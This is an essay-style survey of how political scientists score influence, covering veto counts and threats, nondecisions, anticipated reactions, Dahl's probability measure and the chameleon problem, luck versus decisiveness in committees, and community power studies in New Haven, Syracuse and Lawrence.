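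Ranking presidents by vetoes could nearly reverse a ranking by influence. Gerald Ford faced huge opposition majorities after the 1974 election and relied heavily on the veto because he had few other ways to affect policy. George W. Bush vetoed very little in his first years in office, which Cameron attributes to the deference of Democrats in Congress after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* reports that 37 of 45 presidents used the veto. The other eight would score zero in a ranking by vetoes, although they had the same constitutional power.

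Counting veto threats as well as vetoes can recover some of the missing influence. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied 443 bills of some importance that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. They searched presidential papers, legislative histories and newspapers for veto threats, then checked whether Congress afterwards changed the parts the president objected to. At least two people coded each bill independently, and they agreed on 96% of the threats and 91% of the concessions.

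| What Congress did after a threat | Bills | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no concession | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Made some concessions | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Met all the objections | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A count of vetoes includes all 33 bills on which a veto threat got the president nothing, but none of the ten on which it got him everything he asked for. The sample heavily overrepresents vetoed bills, so the raw numbers exaggerate how often threats ended in a veto. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that in 53% of cases with a threat, Congress made some concessions and the president signed the bill.

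Even this data leaves out bills that never passed, partly because the researchers saw no sound way to sample them. They acknowledged that a threat might make a bill less likely to pass, and that they couldn't measure this. The method also misses cases where a committee softened its bill before the president had said anything.

Some of the concessions may also have been unnecessary. In the bargaining model that fitted the data better, a president sometimes threatens to veto a bill he would have signed, because Congress can't tell whether he means it. When Congress concedes, he has influenced the bill, but a researcher who asked only whether he would really have vetoed the original would give him no credit.

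### Bachrach and Baratz on nondecisions

Most local businessmen don't publish their threats, so someone studying a city has much less evidence. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that pluralists like Dahl had therefore seen only one of the two "faces" of power. Their paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) describes the other as nondecision-making, which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider for the way such arrangements favour some issues over others.

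Part of their case was that anticipated reactions can make someone look stronger than he is. If a president sends Congress only the bills that most members will like, and they all pass, his perfect record doesn't show that he has power over Congress. The same problem arises in counting the successes of a mayor whose proposals always pass.

Bachrach and Baratz's main example of a nondecision comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values were dominant, that the town traditionally settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that keeping quiet was itself a decision, but nobody else had ever made a decision about the grievances, so a record of Springdale's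 decisions would not include them.

They expected the objection that nobody can observe an event that didn't happen. They answered that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values and rules that stop it from becoming an issue. They had already faced a similar objection about ordinary decisions, that a researcher would have to read minds to know why people comply. They replied that courts infer people's intentions from their behavior, and that researchers can do the same.

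These are fair answers for Springdale, where someone had found out what the administrators wanted, but they don't provide a number. If the administrators had one general complaint about how the town treated its schools, it isn't clear whether they suffered one defeat or ten. It is also unclear who should be credited with the veto. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate nondecisions that someone brings about by covert control from those that result from a general mobilization of bias. The distinction matters for scoring because a researcher can credit a veto to a person who used covert control, but has no one to credit when the cause is a tradition of unanimous voting.

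Bachrach and Baratz also mentioned a "rule of misanticipated reactions", which applies when someone gives way to what he thinks another person wants and then finds out he was wrong. Suppose the Mayor drops a tax on hotel rooms because he fears the Merchant will oppose it, but the Merchant owns no hotel and would have welcomed the tax. It would be strange to credit the Merchant with blocking something he liked. To record the dropped tax as a veto, the researcher needs to know what the Merchant wanted as well as what the Mayor feared.

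### Merelman's and Wolfinger's replies

Richard Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), treated this argument as an attempt to rescue the idea of a ruling elite after the pluralists had discredited it. He argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the best evidence of what people now expect. If the Mayor is afraid of the Merchant, he probably learned to be in some earlier fight, which a researcher can find. In the invented town, that was the fight over the business tax. Merelman also noted that even Springdale's small, like-minded elite couldn't always agree.

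One recorded veto might explain years in which nobody proposes a tax, which is a good reason to take rare open fights seriously and perhaps to give them more weight. But the fight may have happened long before the period the researcher studies. The education decisions in *Who Governs?* go back only to 1953, so a count of them would leave out any defeat that school officials learned from in the 1930s. People can also be deterred by what happened to somebody else, or by knowing who holds their mortgage.

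Merelman also cited the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that it must be possible to show a theory is false. Wolfinger found examples that seem to fail this test. By 1970 Bachrach and Baratz had published a book on Baltimore that defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger objected that this definition seems to make every win by a decision-maker a nondecision. The Baltimore examples included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on task forces, and a business association's warm support for racial integration, which the book said helped keep "bourgeois" and militant Black residents divided. If opposing the poor and helping them both count as nondecisions, no behavior by the city's leaders could count against the theory.

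He also argued that the idea relied on unrealistic assumptions, that much of the necessary data was hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data couldn't support sensible conclusions about who had power. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves warned that interviews, Dahl's main source, would be of little use because the people involved might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it, or be too preoccupied with having lost.

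Wolfinger's objections are strong against the broad definition of nondecisions. That definition includes every recorded veto, so a researcher who added nondecisions to the count would count each veto twice. The objections are weaker against a narrow class of cases in which an identifiable person was ready to propose something specific but dropped it because of an identifiable opponent. Whether this happened is an ordinary historical question, and some cases will have left evidence. This class excludes people who have learned not to want something or who never thought of asking for it.

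Wolfinger's own work shows that researchers can sometimes observe anticipation. He told a critic that Mayor Lee's constant worry about his next election was not just an assumption, because he had seen it himself while watching Lee and his top aides. He also noticed that Springdale's village board sometimes gave residents what they wanted for fear that they would otherwise put up rival candidates. School administrators in the same town kept quiet because of its leaders.

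### The bank and the Board of Finance

In Dahl's account of New Haven, voters had indirect influence because Lee worried about elections. This is influence through anticipated reactions, and it would be inconsistent to count it for voters but not for bankers. If Lee dropped one plan because it would lose him votes in a working-class ward and another because the First New Haven National Bank would object, the ward and the bank influenced him in the same way.

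One of Dahl's own interviews suggested that the bank did have this kind of influence. Harold Grabino of the Redevelopment Agency said that nothing happened in town without the bank's support. According to the interviewer's notes, which Domhoff prints, Grabino first suggested that the bank was important because it controlled investment money for redevelopment. He then said that this wasn't the reason and told the interviewer to look at who was on its board of directors.

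A count of successes would miss evidence like Grabino's claim. If redevelopment officials always checked that the bank would support a project before they proposed it, the bank would have no vetoes to count. But it would also have none if it liked everything the officials wanted to do. The interviewer could have distinguished these cases by asking Grabino which projects the agency had dropped or changed because of the bank, and when. His only example was the bank's own site, which is not enough to support a claim about everything done in town.

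A similar dispute arose over the Citizens Action Commission, the committee of businessmen and other prominent people that Lee set up to support redevelopment, which didn't object to his proposals. Critics suggested that the commission, or the interests it represented, might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would want to oppose. Wolfinger answered that its silence was only a small part of Dahl's evidence, and he cited a later book's report that by the early 1960s many people in New Haven thought the mayor controlled the commission. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on reputation, which pluralists had refused to accept as proof when Hunter used it.

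The schools are a clearer case of how the count might have missed businessmen's influence. Domhoff reports that no Economic Notable had a role in any of the eight school decisions Dahl studied, which included an eye-testing programme, rules for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries. Dahl observed that most of the Notables took little interest in the public schools, except in how much they cost. That cost depended on the city's Board of Finance, where most of the members the mayor appointed were businessmen. The board recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and it prepared budget estimates that they could cut but not increase.

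If the board left a school request out of its estimates, the aldermen could not put the money back. School officials who knew this had good reason not to ask for things the board would refuse, and a count of school decisions would not include their restraint. Domhoff concludes that the business community had a "hammerlock" on the schools. But Lee chose the board's members, so he could have picked people who would approve what he wanted, and in that case the board's caution would have reflected his wishes. The rules show that the board could discourage requests, but showing that it did would require finding requests that were dropped, perhaps by comparing what headteachers first asked for with what the school board sent on.

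### Crenson's study of air pollution

Wolfinger complained in 1971 that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. Matthew Crenson published a serious attempt, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, the same year. He compared cities that had the same problem and asked why some acted on it much later than others, rather than looking for hidden vetoes in one city.

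Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago's economy depended on several companies. Crenson found no campaign against regulation led by U.S. Steel, whose executives mostly avoided taking a position. He argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to delay the issue without the company acting. He also gave some weight to Gary's strong party organization.

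He then used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities. Air pollution was less likely to have become a public issue where the leaders believed industry was powerful, even after allowing for how polluted each city was.

Reputation is better evidence in this study than it was in Hunter's. If people give up on a proposal because they believe a company will crush it, their belief stops the proposal, so it is reasonable to measure that belief. A company with an undeserved reputation for ruthlessness could still delay clean-air laws for years.

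The study is much weaker as a basis for counting unrecorded defeats. Gary and East Chicago differed in more ways than who owned the mills, and the survey's correlation between industry's reputation for power and neglect of pollution could have other causes. Perhaps cities with weak civic groups both overrate industry's power and neglect pollution. Even if Crenson was right, it is unclear how many defeats to count for thirteen years without a law, or who suffered them. The study supports the claim that U.S. Steel had influence that a count of Gary's decisions would have missed, but it doesn't measure that influence.

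### Evidence that could fill the gaps

Comparing similar cities is still a good way to find out where to look. Wolfinger notes that at the end of 1963, fourteen years after the federal urban renewal programme began, 29% of American cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people had no project under way. Someone reconstructing decisions in one of these cities might never think about redevelopment, because there would be no decision about it to study. A list of what similar cities had done would at least prompt them to ask why this one had no project.

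The next step is to look for documents from before the public part of a decision. Early drafts, budget requests and internal letters can show that somebody was ready to make a proposal and what it looked like before it changed. Documents written at the time are better than interviews, because a politician asked years later why he dropped a plan may blame the bank rather than admit he lost interest. A researcher who can watch officials at work, as Wolfinger watched Lee, can learn still more, but only about decisions not yet made.

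A change in who holds power can also help reveal unrecorded defeats. Cameron complains that no American president has ever lacked the veto, so researchers can't compare presidents with it to presidents without it. Towns are easier to study this way because merchants retire and banks merge. If the Merchant sells his shop and the Mayor proposes both of the dropped taxes the following month, that is good evidence that the Mayor had been holding them back because of the Merchant. If the Mayor still doesn't propose them, he may never have wanted them much.

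Any rule for adding unrecorded defeats has to be strict, since there is no limit to the things people considered and didn't do. A reasonable rule would require a specific proposal, evidence, dating from the time, that someone meant to make it, and evidence that they dropped it because they expected a particular person to oppose it. Several drafts of the same tax would count once. The researcher should report the scores with and without the added entries, because those entries are less certain than the rest.

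A researcher can also calculate how many missing entries would change the ranking. In the invented town, the Merchant needs only three hidden vetoes to tie with the Mayor and four to pass him, so a researcher who has read only the council minutes should not be confident that the Mayor is the most influential person there. In the larger town, where the mayor initiated thirty proposals and the businessmen vetoed three, the businessmen would need 27 hidden vetoes to tie. That many might exist, but so many abandoned plans ought to have left some trace in the mayor's files, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who believes in them to find a few.

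## Does winning often show that someone has power?

Even if a researcher found every abandoned draft and entered it correctly, the ledger would record only who got their way. People can get their way without affecting the outcome if others want the same thing and would have done it anyway.

Dahl's measure of power, $M = p_1 - p_2$, allows for this by subtracting $p_2$, the chance that B would have done the same thing without A. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to and the chance stays the same, Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading, at least not by asking. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, $M$ is 0.98. $M$ can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise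 have stayed home, goes swimming.

A tally of successes doesn't give either probability. In the invented town's ledger, the Mayor backed the downtown plan and it passed. One success doesn't show whether the plan had a 55% or a 99% chance of passing with his backing. His success rate comes a little closer to $p_1$, because if his five attempts were much alike, winning four suggests that each had about an 80% chance. But Dahl ranked people by success share, which isn't the chance of anything happening, and neither the rate nor the share contains any information about $p_2$.

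Suppose two mayors in different towns each get 80% of their proposals adopted. In one town, such proposals pass 80% of the time whoever makes them, so the mayor's $M$ is zero. In the other, they never pass without the mayor, so $M$ is 0.8.

### Ranking the senators

Dahl came closest to measuring $M$ with numbers in the ranking of 34 US senators that he prepared with James March and David Nasatir in 1956. Ideally, they would have known how often the Senate passed a bill when a senator worked for it ($p_F$), when he worked against it ($p_A$) and when he did nothing ($p_N$). His power when he works for a bill is $p_F - p_N$, and his power when he works against one is $p_N - p_A$. Adding them gives

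$$M^* = (p_F - p_N) + (p_N - p_A) = p_F - p_A.$$

The cases in which a senator did nothing cancel out, which was convenient because a roll call records only votes for and against. But nobody had kept a systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers took each senator's vote as a sign of which side he had been working for.

The 34 senators were all those who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. The researchers compared them two at a time. Walter George of Georgia, for example, ranked above William Knowland of California if the Senate passed a larger proportion of the measures that George favoured and Knowland opposed than of those that Knowland favoured and George opposed. The researchers tabulated 158 of the 561 possible pairs for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy.

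Dahl thought the results roughly matched what people who knew the Senate would expect. George came first on taxes, and five of the six senators who had served longest on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, were in the top twelve. The foreign policy list is odder, with Carl Hayden of Arizona and Warren Magnuson of Washington tied for first and Dennis Chavez of New Mexico next. None of the three had spent even a year of the period on the Foreign Relations Committee. George came fifth, although Dahl said nearly every seasoned observer considered him the most powerful man in the Senate.

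### The chameleon

Dahl saw a serious flaw in using votes this way. A senator might never take a position in advance and always vote as he expects the majority to vote. If he guesses perfectly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against, so $p_F = 1$, $p_A = 0$ and $M^*$ reaches its maximum of 1. In the paired comparisons, the Senate sides with him whenever he and another senator disagree, so he ranks first. Yet he has influenced no one. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and said that the common-sense view is that the Senate has power over the senator.

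A satellite is a chameleon who copies one person. Dahl gave the hypothetical example of Clyde Hoey of North Carolina always following George's lead. Hoey would then rank as high as George without having influenced anyone. In the actual results, George, Hoey and Burnet Maybank of South Carolina were the only senators in the top group on both subjects. Satellites would produce that pattern, but so would three senators from neighbouring states who thought alike.

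A researcher who knew when a senator was only copying the majority could leave out those votes. But roll calls can't show this, and Dahl doubted that anyone could observe enough of what senators did before a vote. He asked where such data were likely to exist if they didn't exist for the Senate.

Dahl's New Haven count gives no credit for merely agreeing with the winning side, but a politician would still score well by proposing what others already want. Suppose he learns that most of the council wants a new park, and hurries to propose one before anybody else does. When the proposal passes, he gets the same credit as someone who spent a year persuading the council.

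The dates on which people took their positions can help show whether the politician influenced the council or followed it. If the council moved towards his view after he announced it, he may have persuaded them. If he changed his mind each time the council did, he was following it. The dates don't help with decisions on which everyone held the same opinion throughout.

### Winning without making a difference

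In a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness, which is what trying adds to luck. In an example from *Power and Luck*, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica if its interests match those of the United States more closely, but that does not make it more powerful. Barry measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome.

A member of a five-person committee that decides by majority can often win through luck. Suppose each member is equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. For any one member, the other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. She wins if at least two of them agree with her, which happens in 11 of the 16 cases, or 68.75% of the time. She is decisive, meaning that changing her vote would change the result, only if the others split two against two, which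 happens in 6 of the 16 cases, or 37.5% of the time.

An onlooker who has no vote, and who favours or opposes each proposal at random, still gets the outcome he wants 50% of the time. Someone who looked only at outcomes might think he had a fair amount of influence.

If $D$ is the chance of being decisive, a member always wins when she is decisive. When she isn't, the others have already settled the result, and it matches her wishes half the time. So

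$$\text{chance of winning} = D + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D) = \frac{1 + D}{2}.$$

For the committee member this is $(1 + 0.375)/2 = 0.6875$, and for the onlooker, whose $D$ is zero, it is 0.5. (Voting theorists call this chance "success", but a success in Dahl's ledger requires having initiated or vetoed something.)

There are two ways to divide the member's 68.75% between luck and influence. If she stayed away and a coin toss settled any tie, she would get what she wanted 50% of the time, so by Barry's definitions she has 50% luck and her vote adds 18.75 points. But she is decisive on 37.5% of votes, twice that figure, because a coin toss would have gone her way on half of those anyway. The economists van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, point out that Barry used "decisiveness" for both quantities. They count a win as luck only if the member could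 not have changed the result, which gives her 31.25% luck and 37.5% power. They also separate her kind of luck from the onlooker's, which requires no action. Their example of the onlooker's kind is a man who is lying on a beach, wanting to be rich, when a passing seagull drops a diamond in his lap.

### When preferences go together

If all combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely, the formula implies that whoever wins more often is also decisive more often, so counting wins can show who has more power. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, say that this link is one reason why researchers have studied voting power much more than voting success. They also note that the link does not hold even when voters' preferences are only mildly related.

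Suppose each proposal has a popularity between 0 and 100%, with all values equally likely, and each of the five members independently supports it with that probability. Every number of yes votes from zero to five is then equally likely, so on average $(5+4+3+3+4+5)/30$, or 80%, of the members are on the winning side. A member is decisive only when the other four split evenly, which happens 20% of the time. Members therefore win more often than in the coin-flip committee, even though they are decisive less often.

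| | Wins | Decisive | Wins by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, independent coin flips | 68.75% | 37.5% | 68.75% |
| Member, proposals differ in popularity | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Member of a bloc of four who always agree | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Fifth member, who agrees with the bloc 90% of the time | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Fifth member, who agrees with the bloc 10% of the time | 10% | 0% | 50% |

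In the last three rows nobody is ever decisive, because the bloc has one more vote than it needs. The fifth member has the same vote and no influence in both of the bottom two rows, but he wins either nine times in ten or once in ten, depending on whether he agrees with the others.

Real committees often vote more like the bloc than like the coin flips. Hörner and colleagues studied nearly 800 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers between 2017 and 2024, all on matters that needed only a qualified majority. They calculated that about 81% would also have passed if unanimity had been required. No government was on the losing side of those votes. Some governments may have bargained hard over the text beforehand and others may not have cared, but their records would look the same.

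With more than two options, it is also less clear who has won. Hörner and colleagues imagine three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, choosing a chief executive from five candidates. The largest shareholder's favourite wins if the candidate with the most first-choice votes is elected, the second's wins in a runoff, and the third's wins in head-to-head contests between every pair of candidates. Two other common methods elect candidates who are nobody's first choice. The shareholders have the same votes and opinions each time, so a count of whose favourite won would partly reflect the voting method.

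To deal with such cases, the researchers measure both how often a voter's top choice is selected and how highly the voter ranks the selected option on average. In their calculations for large American companies, the choice of method changed a shareholder's success by only 1 to 3%. Ordinary power indices, designed for yes-or-no votes, also approximated success well. This gives some support to treating wins as a sign of power. But because the calculations draw shareholders' preferences from probability distributions, they don't show that the people who win most in actual meetings are the most powerful.

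Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, looked at how close EU legislation came to what the European Parliament wanted, and asked whether this was due to the Parliament's own power or to luck, meaning that the other institutions held similar positions. They concluded that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires its agreement, but that it had also been lucky. Their answer depends on models of how the institutions would have bargained, which a count of the Parliament's wins can't provide, even with better records.

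### Can luck be systematic?

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups, such as business owners. He argued that capitalists often get what they want without acting, because governments need a healthy economy to win elections. He called this "systematic luck". It comes from their position in society rather than from chance, but it isn't power unless they could also respond effectively if someone challenged their interests.

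On this view, New Haven's Economic Notables might have benefited from redevelopment because Mayor Lee had his own reasons to rebuild downtown. Their low score would then be correct, even though they did very well that decade.

Lukes and LaDawn Haglund argue in *Power and Luck* that luck is the wrong word for an advantage that continues year after year. Winning a lottery once is luck, but when government actions regularly match a group's interests, something must keep producing the match. Business owners can constrain politicians by deciding where to invest, even without any political intention. Lukes and Haglund cite differences in income distribution between Scandinavia and elsewhere as evidence that political choices affect how much power capitalists have.

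A regular pattern of winning does need an explanation, but Dowding has one, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it power. The more useful part of his argument is the test of whether the Notables could have changed the council's mind if it had turned against their interests. Neither their wins nor their lack of wins shows whether they could have, because the council hardly ever turned against their interests.

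### Power that nobody uses

Lukes noticed a difference between Dahl's two 1957 statements of his idea of power. Dahl first wrote that A has power to the extent that he *can* get B to do something, and later that power seems to involve a successful *attempt*. A person can have an ability without using it, but the New Haven count measures only its use.

Morriss later developed this into a general account of power as an ability to bring about outcomes. Van den Brink and Steffen follow him and say that power exists whether or not anyone exercises it. They describe organisations in which a proposal passes up a chain of officials, any of whom can reject it, but only the person at the top can give final approval. If a clerk rejects a proposal, his boss never sees it. A ledger would record a veto for the clerk and nothing for the boss, although the boss could have rejected it too and the clerk could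 never have got it approved.

Lukes came to agree that power is a capacity. In his second edition, he said he had been wrong in 1974 to define power as something A exercises when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He now accepts that some people never need to use their power, and that others use theirs to benefit someone else.

It is difficult to find out whether someone has an ability they haven't used. A researcher could look at what Dahl called the base of the person's power, such as wealth or a legal right to appoint judges. Dahl thought such studies indispensable, but only because they help to predict how others will respond. A rich man who would lose any fight he started has little power despite his large base. Merelman's advice to look at old fights helps, although a person may have much more power than a researcher would infer from the number of fights.

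### From what people want to what happens

Jack Nagel, a student of Dahl's, proposed a different solution in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975). He treated power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself, so an actor can have power without doing anything. If the Planner draws up only schemes he thinks the Mayor will like, the Mayor's preferences have shaped the town's plans even if the Mayor never mentions them. According to Baldwin, Dahl adopted the change in the 1976 edition of his textbook, *Modern Political Analysis*, because it made anticipated reactions easier to account for.

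Nagel's version also excludes the chameleon, whose vote matches the outcome because he votes for the outcome he expects. If he changed his mind, the Senate would still make the same decision. Nagel's version excludes the onlooker for the same reason.

A match between what someone wanted and what happened is the easiest thing to observe, but it isn't evidence of what caused the outcome. Researchers who compare many people's preferences with many policies face the same problem on a larger scale. To apply Nagel's definition to the Planner, a researcher would have to know what he would have drawn up for a mayor with different tastes. The researcher can find this out if the town elects such a mayor while the Planner still has his job.

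### March's doubts

Dahl's 1957 article ends with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" suggests abandoning the concept of power. He says researchers have to adapt the definition to whatever data they can get, so they are measuring many different things and might as well call them Power 1, Power 2 and so on. The "conceptual theoretician" replies that the ideal definition is worth keeping because it shows how each practical measure falls short.

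James March, Dahl's co-author on the Senate ranking, came to share some of the operationalist's doubts. In *The Power of Power* (1966) he concluded that power was on the whole a disappointing concept for explaining how groups make choices. He set out several models of how groups might choose, and in one of them chance decides who wins.

Chance alone can make some people look powerful. Suppose 64 people each take part in six disputes, and a coin toss settles every one. On average, one person will win all six and another six will win five. A researcher who interviewed these seven would probably find a plausible explanation for their success. But if everyone took part in six more disputes settled the same way, on average fewer than one of the seven would win at least five again.

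This also affects Dahl's main finding. Specialised leaders would put different people at the top of each list, but so would coin tosses. I don't think chance is a serious explanation of New Haven, because the interviews describe how Lee and his staff got particular things done. But the lists alone can't rule it out. Splitting each list into earlier and later decisions would have been a simple check on whether the same people kept winning.

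### Preferences that someone else has shaped

Every test so far takes people's wishes as given. Lukes's best-known objection is that the most effective use of power may be to shape those wishes, so that people accept their position and have no grievance. He cites John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, many of whom had learned to see their subjection as natural.

Suppose the Merchant owns the local newspaper and spends ten years printing stories about shops that closed because of taxes. When the Mayor proposes his business tax, most residents and the whole council sincerely oppose it, and the council rejects it without the Merchant having to intervene. If his stories caused the opposition, he had more influence over the result than anyone else. But a count of vetoes would credit him with none, and a survey would find that the town got what it wanted.

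Polsby, a pluralist, objected to this kind of argument. If researchers may decide what a group's "real" interests are, he complained, they can accuse the group of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them, and no evidence could prove them wrong. Baldwin makes a related point about air pollution in Gary, Indiana. Lukes treats steelworkers who put up with the pollution as acting against their interests, but only by assuming that cleaner air would not have cost them their jobs, which was what they had to worry about.

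Polsby's complaint is a good one when the only evidence of power is that people don't want what the researcher thinks they should. People may accept a bad situation because they get something in return, or because resisting would do them more harm than good. In the Merchant's case, a researcher could avoid the question of real interests by asking whether residents who read the newspaper turned against taxes more than those who didn't. This question concerns what the Merchant caused, and $M$ applies to it as well as it does to Jones and his book.

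### Was the count ever meant to define power?

Baldwin defends Dahl by arguing that the critics mistook a rough working measure for a definition. Dahl's definition covers any way of changing what people do, including keeping subjects off the agenda and shaping beliefs. Baldwin notes that Dahl once worked out that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, which makes "one-dimensional" a strange label for him. Dahl had written in 1957 that a formal definition would be hard to apply, and that researchers would have to use substitutes that differed from one another in important ways.

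Lukes answered in 2015. According to Baldwin, he accepted that the 1957 definition was broad enough to include agenda control and the shaping of beliefs, but argued that it was too broad to have guided the research in *Who Governs?*, since it even included accidental influence. Lukes thinks a concept of power should direct researchers towards certain questions, and that critics therefore had to work out which narrower concept the book had used.

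Baldwin replies that questions can come from anywhere, and that a definition only has to identify its subject. He also denies that the definition clearly included accidents, since "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. Lukes has the stronger case on that point, because Dahl wrote in the same article that $M$ doesn't depend on what A intends, and the father whose son goes swimming didn't intend it.

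Baldwin is right about the larger point, that faults in the count aren't faults in the definition. But the faults still matter, because Dahl used the count to identify the leaders in each issue-area, and his conclusion that the leaders differed depends on it. If the count credits chameleons and misses people who shaped opinion, the lists of leaders may be wrong even if the definition is good. Dahl's theoretician had said that researchers who use defective measures should at least know how they are defective, and this is a fair standard for *Who Governs?* too.

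### When a tally is good evidence

A run of wins is evidence of power to the extent that someone with the same wishes but no influence would have won less often. Suppose a businessman has won seven of eight open fights. If a powerless onlooker who agreed with him had an even chance of getting his way in each fight, he would win seven or more only 3.5% of the time, so the businessman's record is hard to explain as luck. If the town already favored the businessman's side so strongly that the onlooker had a 90% chance in each, he would win seven or more 81% of the time, and the record would be almost no evidence of power.

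Winning a fight is better evidence of power than passing an unopposed proposal, partly because it rules out cases where everybody wanted the same thing. But the winner may still have been lucky, because most of the town may have been on his side before he started. Wins against different opponents are better evidence than repeated wins against one, since they suggest that he doesn't depend on a particular set of allies. A win is also better evidence if he took his position early, when the result was still in doubt.

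It is hard to estimate how the onlooker would have done, but sometimes an earlier period offers a comparison. If three previous mayors had proposed the downtown plan and the Merchant had stopped it each time, the present Mayor's victory would be much stronger evidence of his power than if the plan had never been proposed before.

Dahl's chief critic, Domhoff, provided a comparison of this kind for New Haven. He argued that Lee deserved less credit for clearing the slums because a plan for Oak Street had existed since 1943. But if the plan had been available for a decade and nobody had carried it out, that is a reason to think clearance was unlikely without Lee. The comparison is imperfect because the city had no redevelopment agency until 1950. Another mayor therefore had the plan, the agency and the prospect of federal money for about three years, which isn't long for a project of that size.

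## Have later researchers found better ways to score influence?

Later researchers mostly kept Dahl's idea of following many decisions but changed what they recorded about each one. Some counted who took part. Others compared what people wanted with what happened, then tried to work out whether their preferences had affected the outcome.

### Four lists of leaders in Syracuse

Hunter and Dahl disagreed partly about whether their methods would find the same people. In *Locating leaders in local communities*, Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg (1963) tested this by using several methods in one city, Syracuse, New York. They drew up four lists: people who took part in decisions on 39 local issues, people with a reputation for leadership, heads of the largest organisations, and people active in clubs and voluntary associations.

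The reputation and position measures identified largely the same people, the heads of big businesses and other institutions. The participation measure identified mostly different people, many of them government officials or employees of those institutions. The social activity measure identified a third group. Freeman and his colleagues called the three groups institutional leaders, effectors and activists, respectively.

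So Hunter and Dahl could each have been right about the people their own method was built to find. But the overlap between bosses and their employees revives an old difficulty. A list of participants can't show whether a company's lawyer who sits through every meeting on a new road is following the company president's instructions or his own judgement. It also can't show who won, so a man who went to every meeting and lost every argument would rank near the top.

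The Syracuse comparison therefore shows how much a ranking depends on how the researcher finds the names, but it doesn't measure influence, which Dahl had at least tried to do.

### Twenty-nine issues in Lawrence

The closest thing to a larger version of Dahl's study is *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power* (1991), by the political scientist Paul Schumaker. He followed 29 issues that came up between 1977 and 1987 in Lawrence, Kansas, a university city of 56,000 people. They included several shopping malls, the closing of rural schools and an attempt to get rid of the city manager. He picked issues on which he had opinion surveys. He interviewed 36 officials and 203 other participants, and drew on five surveys of between 269 and 611 residents.

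He also contacted the hundred people a reputational study had ranked as most influential in town. Only 45% of them said they had been directly involved in any of the 29 issues, which fits what Freeman and his colleagues had found.

Schumaker kept track of who had initiated proposals, but he didn't base his scores on it. He asked what people wanted, and recorded the percentage in favour of each proposed change among elected representatives, administrators, "notables" (35 people known for their wealth or standing), group leaders, other activists and ordinary citizens. To score the outcome, he asked the participants how satisfied they were with it on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated

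$$\text{policy change} = \frac{100 + \text{supporters' mean satisfaction} - \text{opponents' mean satisfaction}}{2}.$$

If the supporters of a change averaged 75 and its opponents 25, the issue scored 75. This improves on Dahl's rule because it allows for partial wins. If the Merchant in the invented town lost the vote on the downtown plan but got a road moved away from his warehouse, he would be fairly satisfied, which would lower the plan's score.

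However, the formula would give a score of 50 both to a compromise that delighted both sides and to one that both sides hated. It also relies on people's memories. Schumaker interviewed the officials in 1984, seven years after the earliest issue, and some may have got used to decisions they had once fought.

| | Issues that went their way | Correlation with outcomes | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
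| Elected representatives | 88% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Citizens | 72% | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Notables | 72% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Other activists | 71% | 0.43 | −0.19 |
| Group leaders | 70% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Administrators | 65% | 0.33 | −0.24 |

The first column gives each group's success rate, leaving out ties and issues on which the group was evenly split. Every group did well, and even the administrators got their way on about two issues in three. The groups could all succeed because they often agreed. On nine issues, no group's dominant preference went against the outcome, so each of those issues counted as a win for nearly every group.

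The representatives come first in every column, but they would not necessarily have come first in Dahl's count. By their own account, they initiated only 5% of the issues they took part in. They mostly voted on other people's proposals, so their rank under Dahl's rule would depend on whether voting a proposal down counts as vetoing it. Similarly, the local newspaper initiated none of the 26 issues on which it took a position, but it was on the winning side in 77% of them, a higher rate than any other group involved in more than three issues.

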